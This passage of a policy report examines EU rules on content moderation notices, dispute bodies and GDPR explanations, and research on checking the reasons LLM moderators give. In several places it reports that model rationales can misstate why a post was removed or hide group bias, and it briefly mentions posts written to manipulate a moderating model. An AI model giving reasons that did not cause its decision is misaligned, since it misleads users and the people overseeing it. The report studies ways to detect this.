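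Both recommendations about notices resemble what Article 17 now requires in the EU, but neither would show users what in a post had triggered the model. The Brazilian user could have learned that an automated system had applied the nudity rule, but not that the system had failed to detect the text.

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to, though not necessarily adopted, 326 of the Board's recommendations, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta also said that the Board would, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. This could help suspended users, since the dispute settlement bodies have had so little content to review in their cases.

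### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights measures this in two ways. One is the share of cases in which the platform ends up handling the content as User Rights recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The share was 64.9% overall, close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

The other measure is the share of cases where users get what they asked for, either because the platform concedes early or because it carries out a decision in their favour. By this measure, users succeeded in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

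If Mara's platform were Facebook, the second figure would be more relevant to her, though it isn't her exact chance of success because it covers many kinds of dispute and only one body. But a user who reads that User Rights finds against platforms in 84.4% of cases could easily think their chances are far better than they are.

Appeals Centre Europe has no comparable figures because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did. It had sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society organisations' disputes, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the other cases, they had rejected the decision or hadn't replied. In an earlier, more encouraging count, Meta had carried out about 100 of the Centre's reversals and TikTok roughly half by August 2025, according to Courthouse News. In November 2026, the Centre still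 said it had poor visibility into what platforms do with its decisions.

Eder and colleagues point out that platforms must publish the share of the bodies' decisions they implement. A regulator could therefore compare each platform's figure with the bodies' own figures, if the bodies learn the outcomes.

### Who should pay for a review?

Reviews are free for users. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei argue that this has replaced a fee structure meant to improve quality with one that encourages quantity. They write from their experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of online platforms on dispute settlement. The platforms pay for the reviews, so they have an interest in the outcome.

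In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment that recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and added an outside dispute process. Providers' decisions became more accurate, but in this design the outcome of a dispute bound the platform, and users paid a fee that was "not negligible", which they got back if they won. The Commission's 2020 draft of the DSA adopted this fee model. The final law made the decisions non-binding and reduced the fee to an optional, nominal one.

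Competition then eliminated the fee, according to Sullivan and colleagues. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges loses cases to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never charged it. Italy's body mentioned a ten-euro fee on its website but dropped it in practice. Hungary's regulator set a fee of about ten euros for the body there, then reduced it to zero in March 2026.

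A refundable fee should discourage weak cases. If p is the user's estimate of the chance of winning, V the value of getting the post back and f the fee, and the user's time costs nothing, filing is worthwhile when

pV > (1 − p)f, or p > f / (V + f).

Suppose Mara values having her post restored at €20. If filing carries a €5 fee that is refunded when she wins, she should file if she thinks her chance of winning is above 20%. With no fee, she loses nothing by filing, however weak her case is.

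But p is Mara's own estimate, which depends on the notice. If she knows about rule 4.5, she might put her chance at 80% and pay. If she knows only "hate speech", she might put it at 10% and give up, although her case is equally strong. A fee would therefore deter some of the people already disadvantaged by vague notices. It would also deter more people when platforms ignore the decisions. If Mara expected her platform to carry out only half of the decisions against it, a win would be worth €10 to her, and the threshold would rise to 33%.

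Defenders of free reviews say they improve access for users. The Hungarian regulator said its change removed a barrier for users, though Sullivan and colleagues think competition from two other bodies could also explain it. Eder and colleagues don't address the access argument, but they see benefits for the platforms that pay. A platform can learn from a well-reasoned decision that it applies a policy inconsistently or has set a threshold badly, and if it fixes the problem, it will have fewer disputes to pay for.

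That reply depends on the decisions being well reasoned and on platforms reading them. Appeals Centre Europe said in spring that it would start telling platforms and users more about why it made each decision, which suggests that its earlier explanations were thin. The record of defaults gives little reason to assume that platforms read the decisions.

The overturn rates can't settle the dispute. Defenders can say that a body flooded with frivolous cases wouldn't find against platforms 59% or 74% of the time. Critics can answer that these rates leave out ineligible disputes, and that bodies competing for users have a reason to be generous to them. The bodies' incentives may also differ depending on how they are paid. Sullivan and colleagues say the platform pays no matter who wins, which rewards a body for taking on more cases. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September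 for disputes about illegal content, says platforms will pay the costs of decisions against them. If it earned nothing from its other decisions, it would have a financial reason to find for the user.

The laboratory result doesn't settle the question either, because the DSA changed both features of the design. If platforms' decisions have become no more accurate, the cause could be the missing fee or platforms' freedom to ignore the outcome. Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical study. Researchers could start with Hungary, comparing the disputes its body received before and after March 2026 to see whether the free ones were weaker.

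## Must the stated reason be the real one?

A dispute settlement body can find in Mara's favour without anyone learning why the model flagged her post. Her platform may still have broken the law by giving her a false reason. Article 17 of the DSA does not expressly address whether a platform must give the actual reason its model flagged a post or may give a different one.

A platform that tells Mara she didn't make her disapproval clear is easy to criticise, because that reason is both incorrect and unfaithful. It is harder to judge a reason that justifies a removal but didn't cause it. Suppose the man from the bus also has an account and posts "Get off our bus, [slur]." The model removes his post because of the word alone, and would also have removed any post that quoted it. The platform tells him, "Your post demeans a person on the basis of ethnicity, which breaks rule 4.2." That is a valid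 ground for removing the post, but it played no part in the model's decision.

### What "relied on" could mean

Article 17 requires a platform to state the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". In ordinary English, people rely on a fact only if it makes a difference to what they decide. On this causal reading, the man's notice breaches Article 17, because it gives an attack on a person as the basis of the decision when only the word affected the decision.

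Other items on the list support the causal reading. The platform must also state whether it acted on a report and whether it used automation. Neither fact helps to justify a removal, because whether a post breaks rule 4.2 doesn't depend on how it was found. These items make sense only if the statement is partly a record of how the decision was made.

On the alternative reading, the stated reason need not match what happened inside the model, because Article 17 applies to the provider's decision. An organisation can adopt a reason that someone else drafted, as a minister does by signing a civil servant's letter. If the platform adopts "demeans a person" as its reason, it relies on that fact. This reading better fits the wording about contractual grounds, which requires the platform to explain why the content "is considered to be incompatible" with its terms. That calls for an argument that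 the content breaks the terms rather than an account of how the decision was reached.

The comparison with a minister is weaker when nobody signs the decision. In Mara's case, the LLM moderator returned a label and the platform's software sent a template, so no one at the company adopted a reason for removing her post. If the platform answers that it adopted its reasons in advance, when it decided to remove whatever the model labelled "4.2", then it relied on the label, and the truthful explanation would be "Our system labelled your post 4.2".

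The two phrases can also be read as separate requirements. The platform would have to report truthfully which facts influenced its decision, and also argue that the post breaks the rule. The man's notice would then meet the second requirement but not the first. This seems the most natural reading, because it gives each phrase its own meaning.

A platform may not know which words affected its model's decision, and Article 17(4) requires precision only as far as "reasonably possible". That limit can excuse omitting a detail, but it can hardly excuse inventing one. The causal reading also doesn't require the platform to explain the model's internal calculations, and for both posts, naming the word would be enough.

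### What a user needs in order to appeal

Article 17(4) also requires the statement to let the user seek redress effectively. A complaint is decided by whether the post broke a rule, so one can argue that users need to know only the case against the post, not how the moderator reached its decision.

The man from the bus fits this argument. Any appeal he makes should fail whichever reason he is given, because no exception protects his post. The accurate notice, "Your post contains a slur", would have given him no better argument than the inaccurate one he received.

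Mara is worse off. Her notice reads, "Your post repeats a slur without making clear that you disapprove of it." She objects that her last sentence, "We should be ashamed," makes it clear. The reviewer has ten seconds, and the notice makes it look as if the system has already considered the exception for quotations and found her condemnation too weak. Her last sentence doesn't mention the slur, so the reviewer decides the point is debatable and upholds the removal.

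If the notice had given the word itself as the reason, Mara could have replied that rule 4.5 allows quotations and that nothing in the notice suggested anyone had applied that exception. The reviewer would then have had to apply it without an earlier judgment to defer to. Her appeal failed because the false reason made it look as if the model had already ruled out the exception, when the model had never applied it.

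A wrong reason therefore does harm only when it hides a good argument against the removal. A platform that sends notices automatically can't know in advance when that will happen, which is a practical objection to letting it choose any reason that sounds valid.

### A right to the principles "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a separate right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case.

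A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. According to the judgment on BAILII, CK then received a score that suggested her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation appeared to describe a different decision from the one that led to the refusal.

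A Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision "was actually based on the information provided". The Court of Justice answered that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the result the company had reported to her, the company also had to explain the difference.

This ruling is the best legal authority for requiring the stated reason to be the real one. The Court also held that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". A valid ground that the company found afterwards wouldn't fit that wording, because it didn't lead to the decision.

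The Court held that a company can't satisfy its duty to explain by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company still has this duty when its system is complex, so a platform couldn't refuse to explain merely because language models are hard to interpret. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

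A counterfactual explanation for Mara might read: "Without the slur, your post would have stayed up. A clearer condemnation would have made no difference." Her platform could truthfully write this only if it had run both edited versions of the post through its moderation system.

The judgment gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. An expert had told the Vienna court that CK should receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a full year, so that she could verify her own. The Court of Justice held that a company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A platform that treats its prompt as a trade secret would therefore have to show it to a regulator or court, which might not let Mara see it.

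### When the GDPR covers a removal

Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. No person reviewed Mara's post, so its removal meets the first condition.

If an employee approves an LLM's decision to remove content after only a glance at its rationale, the removal would probably still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions. In a consultation draft on how the GDPR and the DSA fit together, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that a removal counts as solely automated if the human involvement isn't meaningful. The same applies if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation, a test from an earlier Court of Justice ruling on credit scores.

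The second condition is harder to meet. The draft acknowledges only that some removals could affect users significantly, and it cites older guidance in which significant effects include a lasting impact on the person, exclusion or discrimination. Losing one three-sentence post probably isn't significant enough. If the removal were Mara's fifth strike and she lost her account, she would have a much stronger claim, and an explanation of the suspension would presumably have to cover the removals that led to it.

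The draft drew 33 responses, more than half of them from companies and business associations. Google (2025) objected to expanding Article 22 to cover automated moderation, which it said the DSA expressly authorises. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, wanted the board to stress that a platform can comply with the DSA and still process personal data unlawfully.

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) explains that the guidelines now recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest. They also treat the DSA as providing the safeguards required by Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, the exception for automated decisions that EU or national law authorises.

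Both changes help platforms. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, and the guidelines point to one. They also matter for sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin. Automated decisions generally can't use such data, but the GDPR allows it for reasons of substantial public interest if the law provides suitable safeguards. Hate speech moderation could hardly work if the GDPR didn't allow this.

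An exception to the ban doesn't cancel the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions whichever exception permits them. A platform could reply that the Court of Justice based its reasoning on the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3), which mentions decisions based on contract or consent but not those authorised by law. That reply isn't very convincing, since the DSA gives Mara a right to contest the removal anyway and, like CK, she needs to understand the decision to contest it. The exception also may not cover her case, because the board made the change in its section on reports of illegal content, whereas Mara's platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. If the platform relied on its contract with her instead, Article 22(3) would apply directly.

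The guidelines can't settle what Article 17 of the DSA means, because the board wrote in the draft that interpreting the DSA itself was a task for the authorities that enforce it and for the EU courts. So the two laws leave Mara with different rights.

| | DSA, Article 17 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The platform | The user, by asking |
| Decisions covered | Removals and other restrictions, automated or not | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |
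| Timing | By the date the restriction takes effect | Normally within a month of the request |
| Content | Facts relied on, the ground, and why it applies | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Must the reason be the real one? | Unsettled | Yes, at the level of procedure and principles |

Mara has at least six months to file an internal complaint, so she could ask for the GDPR explanation first. The platform might answer that removing one post isn't significant enough to require an explanation, or that the principle it applied was rule 4.2. The second answer would be false if the model treated every slur as a violation, with no exception for quotations. These rights could change, since the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) would amend the GDPR.

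### What courts have ruled

Danny Mekić's two cases against X tested both laws. According to Leiden University (2025), he had written a newspaper article about planned EU legislation against child abuse and posted about it on X. He thought the legislation would enable mass surveillance. Other users then told him they couldn't find him. X's systems may have linked his post to child sexual exploitation by misclassifying criticism of a law against abuse as abuse itself.

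In the DSA case, X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had restricted an account and not a particular post, and that it had informed Mekić three times between October 2023 and January 2024. The Court of Amsterdam found that X had failed to give him a clear and specific statement of reasons. By then X had admitted that the post broke none of its rules and had lifted the restriction, so correcting the mistake didn't make up for the inadequate notice.

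But X's first reply was vague rather than false, so the ruling is good authority against notices that mention only "automated systems" and weaker against a specific but false reason. If X had told Mekić that his account looked like a source of spam, he would have argued that he was no spammer, and might never have learned that X had associated him with child exploitation.

One day before the DSA ruling, the same court ordered X to comply with Mekić's requests under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR or pay €4,000 a day, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The court thus applied these rights to a restricted social media account. X appealed, and the two sides were back in court in March 2025, so the first ruling may not be final.

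A court in Ghent also ruled for a user under the GDPR, and Meta, like X in the DSA case, lost because of information it had left out. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had failed to disclose its use of automated decision-making, the logic behind it and its expected consequences.

As of early December 2026, no European court appears to have ruled on whether an LLM's rationale gave the real reason for a removal. Such a case would be hard to bring. CK had grounds for suspicion because the refusal didn't match a very good score. When an LLM writes its rationale to fit the verdict, the user has no such mismatch to notice, and the platform holds the evidence that could expose a false reason.

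### The case for reasons as justification

Courts and public authorities have long given reasons to show that a result is lawful. Nobody asks a judge whether the conclusion came before the arguments. Human moderators can rationalise too, for example by removing a post on sight and then looking for a rule that fits. If this is legally acceptable for an employee, defenders of the justifying view can ask why a model should be held to a stricter standard.

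Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, offers the fullest theoretical case for explanations written by a model that didn't make the decision. Huang argues that accuracy can't be the main standard in hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the right result, and that the legitimacy of these decisions depends on the quality of the justification and the user's chance to take part. Huang therefore recommends that LLMs write explanations for decisions made by older classifiers or human reviewers, and cites research in which models explained difficult cases well after people told them the outcome.

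A model that explains a decision it didn't make can identify the real cause only by inference or luck. This may not matter for Huang's purposes, as long as the explanation addresses the facts, the rule, the context and the user's concerns. Mara's one-sentence notice would fail that demanding standard. Huang also accepts that explanations can be biased or hallucinated and so can't always be relied on, and wants users to be able to challenge them and experts to review the result.

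The emphasis on taking part is hard to reconcile with invented reasons, though. If Mara spends her complaint defending her tone, she is debating something that never influenced the decision. The comparison with people is also limited. We tolerate rationalising by judges and human moderators largely because we can't prove it, which doesn't make it acceptable. A platform can check its model's stated reason by rerunning the model on an altered post, but it can't recreate the conditions in which an employee made a decision.

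*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on automated public administration in the EU, treats the duty to give reasons as a way to control public power. Platforms are private companies, but Huang's own starting point is that they exercise power over speech without a constitutional or democratic mandate. If reasons help to control that power, they have to describe how a platform used it.

### What a fresh review leaves uncorrected

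Defenders of the justifying view can also say that a fresh review makes up for a false reason. A reviewer who ignores the notice and compares Mara's post with rules 4.2 and 4.5 should restore it, and the false reason will then have done her no lasting harm. Dispute settlement bodies already review removals in much this way when they have access to the post.

A complaint corrects the error only for the person who makes it. If the model ignores rule 4.5, every other quotation it removed stays down. The platform may also draw the wrong lesson from successful complaints. If each notice cited unclear disapproval, staff could rewrite the prompt's guidance on what counts as disapproval, even though the model never considers the exception. Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, warns that flawed human oversight can lead moderation systems to repeat errors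 and make them normal.

A reason that would justify a removal but isn't the real one can also cause trouble outside the appeal. Suppose the platform does have a rule 4.6 that requires users to mask quoted slurs, and Mara's notice cites it. The removal is justified, so she doesn't complain. She replaces most of the slur with asterisks and posts the text again. The model flags masked slurs as readily as unmasked ones, so it removes the new post, and she gets a second strike even though she followed the rule in the notice.

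False reasons can also hide discrimination. In Wang and Song's experiment, models judged identical sentences differently depending on the group, and their rationales didn't mention it. Suppose an LLM moderator enforces rule 4.6 strictly for slurs against one ethnic group and hardly at all for slurs against another. Every removal would have a valid ground, so a reviewer who looks at one post at a time would confirm each removal and miss the pattern. But Vargas Penagos points out that Article 14(4) of the DSA requires platforms to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with respect for users' fundamental rights.

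A faithful notice might not expose discrimination either. "Your post contains the word '[slur]'" would be true, but Mara couldn't tell from it that the platform tolerates other slurs. She would need to know whether the platform would have removed a similar post about a different group. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the data comes close to this, but it concerned CK's own data, whereas the ethnicity in Mara's post is her neighbour's. The risk of discrimination is therefore a better argument for counterfactual explanations than for truthful notices alone.

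A strict duty to give the real reason would have a drawback. A platform afraid of naming the wrong cause could say only "Our systems found a violation", which is faithful but nearly useless. Article 17(4) limits this by requiring the notice to be specific enough for an appeal. The most defensible rule is probably that a platform may argue any ground that fits the post, but may claim it relied on a fact only if it has evidence that the fact affected the decision. Under that rule, the man from the bus would receive the same rule number with an explanation that claimed less. Mara would learn that the word itself was the problem, and could point to rule 4.5.

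## How could stated reasons be made easier to check?

A moderation system that returns only a label gives the platform no evidence of what caused a removal. Some researchers have built AI moderators that link each verdict to a rule or to past cases. Platforms could also test their own systems, keep fuller records and change how they review complaints. Most of the evidence for these ideas concerns the accuracy of verdicts and rarely shows whether anyone could check the reasons.

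### Naming the violated rules

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) present Latent Policy Guardrail, a guard model that has to name the rules behind every "unsafe" verdict. The model receives the content with a numbered list of rules. It always analyses the author's intent first, then picks out and assesses the relevant rules, and finally returns "safe" or a short string such as "unsafe, policy 2". Training penalises a wrong rule number as well as a wrong verdict.

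A rule number is informative only if the verdict depends on that rule. To test this in other models, Li, Zhao and Xiao removed only the violated rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom rules, switched in only 36%.

LPG had the highest accuracy on a test that included such deletions, at 72.2%, just above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Li, Zhao and Xiao don't report LPG's own switching rate or how often it cites the right rule.

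Citing the right rule is hard even for large models. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports results from a test built from Reddit comments and each community's own rules. Half the comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2's best score was 57.7%. Newer models may do better.

LPG is fast because it replaces its first two stages with ten "latent tokens", which are numerical states instead of words. It takes about 0.75 seconds per item, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Nobody can read the latent tokens, so a reviewer gets a rule number but no explanation of why it applies. That may be a smaller loss than it seems, since written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision.

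The bigger problem for Mara is that she couldn't tell from "unsafe, policy 4.2" whether the model had taken rule 4.5 into account. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, has more detailed labels, which record whether a case meets each rule's condition, whether one rule overrides another, and whether the rules together settle the outcome. In that format, Mara's result might read "4.2 met, 4.5 not met", and she could dispute the finding on 4.5 directly. The platform could also delete rule 4.5 from the prompt and rerun the model on a set of quotations. If the verdicts stayed the same, the model probably wasn't applying the exception.

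### Why a prompt isn't enough

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving a model the moderation policy as a prompt can't provide stable governance by itself. The model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's prompt, and a post can contain text meant to manipulate the model. And if a model replaces moderators who used to discuss borderline cases, the community loses the people who would notice that a rule works badly.

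This argument does not rest on an experiment, but LPG's developers found some support for it. Reordering the same rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%, although some of its individual verdicts changed with the order.

Neumann and colleagues want platforms to test how much changing the prompt changes the verdicts, disclose more and let users appeal. They also want LLMs to do no more than assist people, which would require much more human labor. TikTok automated roughly 98 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026. If its moderators for the EU had decided those cases too, each would have had to decide about one every two minutes, on top of their existing work. Human decisions seem more realistic for appeals and borderline posts than for every removal.

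### Past cases as reasons

A platform could also justify a removal by pointing to similar posts it has already judged. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CaseLaw, developed at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A model extracts key passages and the main claim from a post. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. The library also stores a rationale for each case, but the system doesn't use the rationales in the vote.

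Suppose 12 cases were similar enough to Mara's post to count, and nine of them were removals. The notice could state the vote and show her the closest cases. If those cases involved people hurling the slur at someone, she could answer that she was quoting it. This reason would be faithful in one important respect, because the votes did decide the outcome. But it wouldn't explain why the system rated the posts as similar. For example, the extraction step might have dropped "We should be ashamed", and the reviewer would need to see the extracted text to notice the omission.

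Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women and set aside 5,000 for testing. They then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while the strongest competitor, Class-RAG, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. This result is encouraging for rules like 4.5, but moderators first have to find and relabel the affected cases.

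The library needs a lot of maintenance. The table shows how its size and composition affected macro-F1, a performance score that combines precision and recall and weights each label equally.

| Case library | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 balanced, distinct cases | 83.8% |
| Only 1,000 cases | 64.0% |
| Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3% |
| Three-quarters of cases nearly duplicates | 69.5% |

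Lu and colleagues didn't test whether users understand the cases or can use them in an argument. Showing users other people's removed posts would also raise privacy problems, and a paraphrase might leave out the detail that matters.

Precedents are weaker evidence of the real reason for a decision when a model only reads them. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models, Jev and Laya, five similar past decisions along with the full list of rules. Jev chose the exact outcome 5 to 22 percentage points more often, depending on the test. Laya's results ranged from 1 point worse to 9 points better.

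On a test of Facebook's hate speech policy, Jev was most accurate when given only similar posts labelled with arbitrary codes, without the rules. It scored 52.5%, compared with 29.4% when it had the rules but no precedents. A model can therefore return the right rule number by copying a similar post's label. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that precedents can repeat past bias. If moderators used to remove quotations like Mara's, the system may keep removing them and cite the earlier removals as its reason.

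### Tests on the platform's own removals

Unlike outsiders, a platform can run counterfactual tests on its own removals. Each week it could sample 1,000 removals, change one feature that the rationale mentions in each post, and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. If the rationale failed this test in 80 cases, the estimated failure rate would be 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. Running the original and three edited versions of each post five times would take 20,000 runs a week, which is modest for a company that removes a million posts a month. Checking that each edit changes only one thing would probably cost more than the computing.

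Mara couldn't tell from the failure rate whether her own notice was true. To find out, the platform would have to test her post when she complained. If adding a clear condemnation didn't change the verdict, the platform should withdraw its claim that she hadn't made her disapproval clear.

Training on a benchmark can also inflate a model's score on it. DynaGuard-4B, whose training data included the DynaBench benchmark, was 71.8% accurate on the original version but 59.5% accurate on the version with reordered and deleted rules. A platform therefore needs new test cases regularly, preferably from someone outside the team that trains the model.

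### A record of each decision

None of these tests can explain an old removal if nobody knows which model and prompt produced it. The platform could record both when it removes the content and give the user a reference number for that record.

| Field | Invented record for Mara's post |
|---|---|
| Post | Full text as removed |
| Classifier | Version 31, score 0.88, removal threshold 0.95 |
| LLM moderator | Model version, and prompt 212 with its full text |
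| Output | "4.2", plus any rationale |
| Deciding step | LLM moderator, no person |
| Notice | "Hate speech" template, version 7 |

Suppose staff had shortened the policy for prompt 212 and left out rule 4.5. A reviewer who opened the record would see that the model never received the exception. Mara's removal would then be easy to explain, and the platform could search for other quotations it had removed with the same prompt.

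Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 5 kilobytes each, records of the 259 million actions TikTok reported for the second half of 2025 would take up about 1.3 terabytes, excluding images and videos. The platform would need to store each prompt only once. Keeping removed posts and the personal data in them is a more serious problem, so the records would need access limits and a deletion date.

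Even a reference number would help some users. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, reports that missing reference numbers and incomplete feedback make it nearly impossible for people to follow up on decisions or preserve evidence. HateAid also suspects TikTok and X of automating decisions without labelling them, because their processing times are so uniform. A record of whether a person or an automated system made each decision could confirm or refute this.

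Records don't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol process the same posts five times, the five closest precedents changed for 8% to 12% of posts. With their own extraction model, the precedents never changed between runs. A platform that rents its model also depends on the supplier to keep the old version available. A record can show the model's input and output, but someone still has to run a test to find out which words affected the output.

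### Judging the post before reading the rationale

The platform could have reviewers record a provisional decision before they read the AI's rationale, to keep fluent wording from swaying them. The software would save both this decision and the final one. If reviewers often switched from "restore" to "uphold" after reading the rationale, an auditor could check whether those switches were right.

Lu and colleagues used a related method to check their labels. Reviewers judged a random 10% of each batch double-blind, and moderators had to revise the labels unless agreement exceeded 95%. This measures consistency, so two people who share a misconception would pass. It also doesn't show how well review works in appeals, where the reviewer already knows that the platform removed the post.

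The complaint can also reveal the rationale to the reviewer. If Mara writes "I thought it was obvious that I disapproved", the reviewer learns what the notice accused her of and may start judging her tone. It would help if the reviewer read the post and the rules before the complaint.

If the extra step took 20 seconds per complaint, handling the 15.3 million complaints that Facebook and Instagram received in half a year would take 85,000 more hours, the work of about 100 full-time reviewers. The platforms could first try the step on a random sample and compare the results with their normal process.

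### Audits and researcher access

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines audits of 19 platforms and search engines and concludes that legal duties to disclose don't make the disclosures reliable unless someone verifies them.

In the first round of audits, every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall result, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. One negative conclusion is enough to make the whole result negative, so the companies may have done better than this suggests. But auditors have found problems with appeals. KPMG, which audits platforms itself, reports that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in a later round, especially the rules on internal complaints.

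Platforms have considerable influence over what the auditor measures. In BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, X was responsible for interpreting its obligations and developing benchmarks. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating, and would otherwise have rated X "positive with comments". It therefore found no outright failure on statements of reasons or internal complaints. Whether Article 17 requires platforms to give the real reason is unsettled, so a platform that sets its own benchmark can choose the easier interpretation.

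X replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after a relatively critical report, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The change may have had other causes, but an auditor that can lose a client has a reason to be lenient. FTI has still rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has put the audits and risk reports into a public, searchable library, so anyone can look up how an auditor tested compliance with Article 17.

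With access to decision records, an auditor could select 500 removals itself, rerun the moderation system on edited versions of the posts, and compare the results with the reasons given in the notices. The platform would pay for the audit, and the auditor would need staff who can test language models.

Article 40 also lets researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the law's failure to define "data" by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. To check individual notices, researchers would need the removed posts, prompts and rationales. They would also need new runs of the model, which a right to data doesn't clearly include.

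Access is improving slowly. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Regulators have stronger powers, because Article 40 also lets them ask the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms.

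### Would detailed reasons help people evade the rules?

Platforms object that people can learn how to avoid detection from a precise reason. Some moderators don't want to disclose their prompts because they fear "easier circumvention", according to Neumann and colleagues, who don't measure whether disclosure has this effect.

Some details are riskier to disclose than others. If notices included scores, the man from the bus could edit his insult until its score fell from 0.88 to just below 0.60, where the platform leaves posts up. The full prompt might show him which coded spellings the platform had missed. These are good reasons to keep scores and prompts out of notices.

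Hiding the word and the rule is much harder to justify. The man knows which word he used, and the rulebook is public. He might mask the slur next time, but he could have guessed to do that from the label "hate speech" alone. He might also add "We should be ashamed" to his insults so that they look like quotations. That risk comes from having rule 4.5 at all, and from any model that applies it superficially. But the exception is already in the rulebook, so leaving it out of Mara's notice would mainly hurt people who hadn't read the rules.

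The objection also doesn't apply to reviewers and regulators, who can see the prompt and scores in confidence. The platform could therefore give each of them a different level of detail about Mara's removal.

| Proposal | What Mara could check | What the reviewer could check | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule numbers, including exceptions | Whether the system marked rule 4.5 as "not met" | Whether that fits her post | Whether deleting a rule changes verdicts |
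| Precedents | Whether the cases resemble hers | Whether moderators labelled them correctly | Whether the library treats groups equally |
| Counterfactual tests | The result for her post, if she complains | Whether the stated reason affected the verdict | How often stated reasons fail |
| Decision record | Whether a person took part | Whether the prompt contained rule 4.5 | Whether notices match the records |
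| Provisional decision first | Nothing directly | Their own view before reading the rationale | How often the rationale changes decisions |
| Audits and data access | Published results, but not her case | Nothing about her case | Whether the platform's own figures hold up |

Mara would still have to trust the platform's account of the test and the record. A dispute settlement body could check both for her if the platform sent it the record along with the post, but platforms often don't send these bodies even the post.
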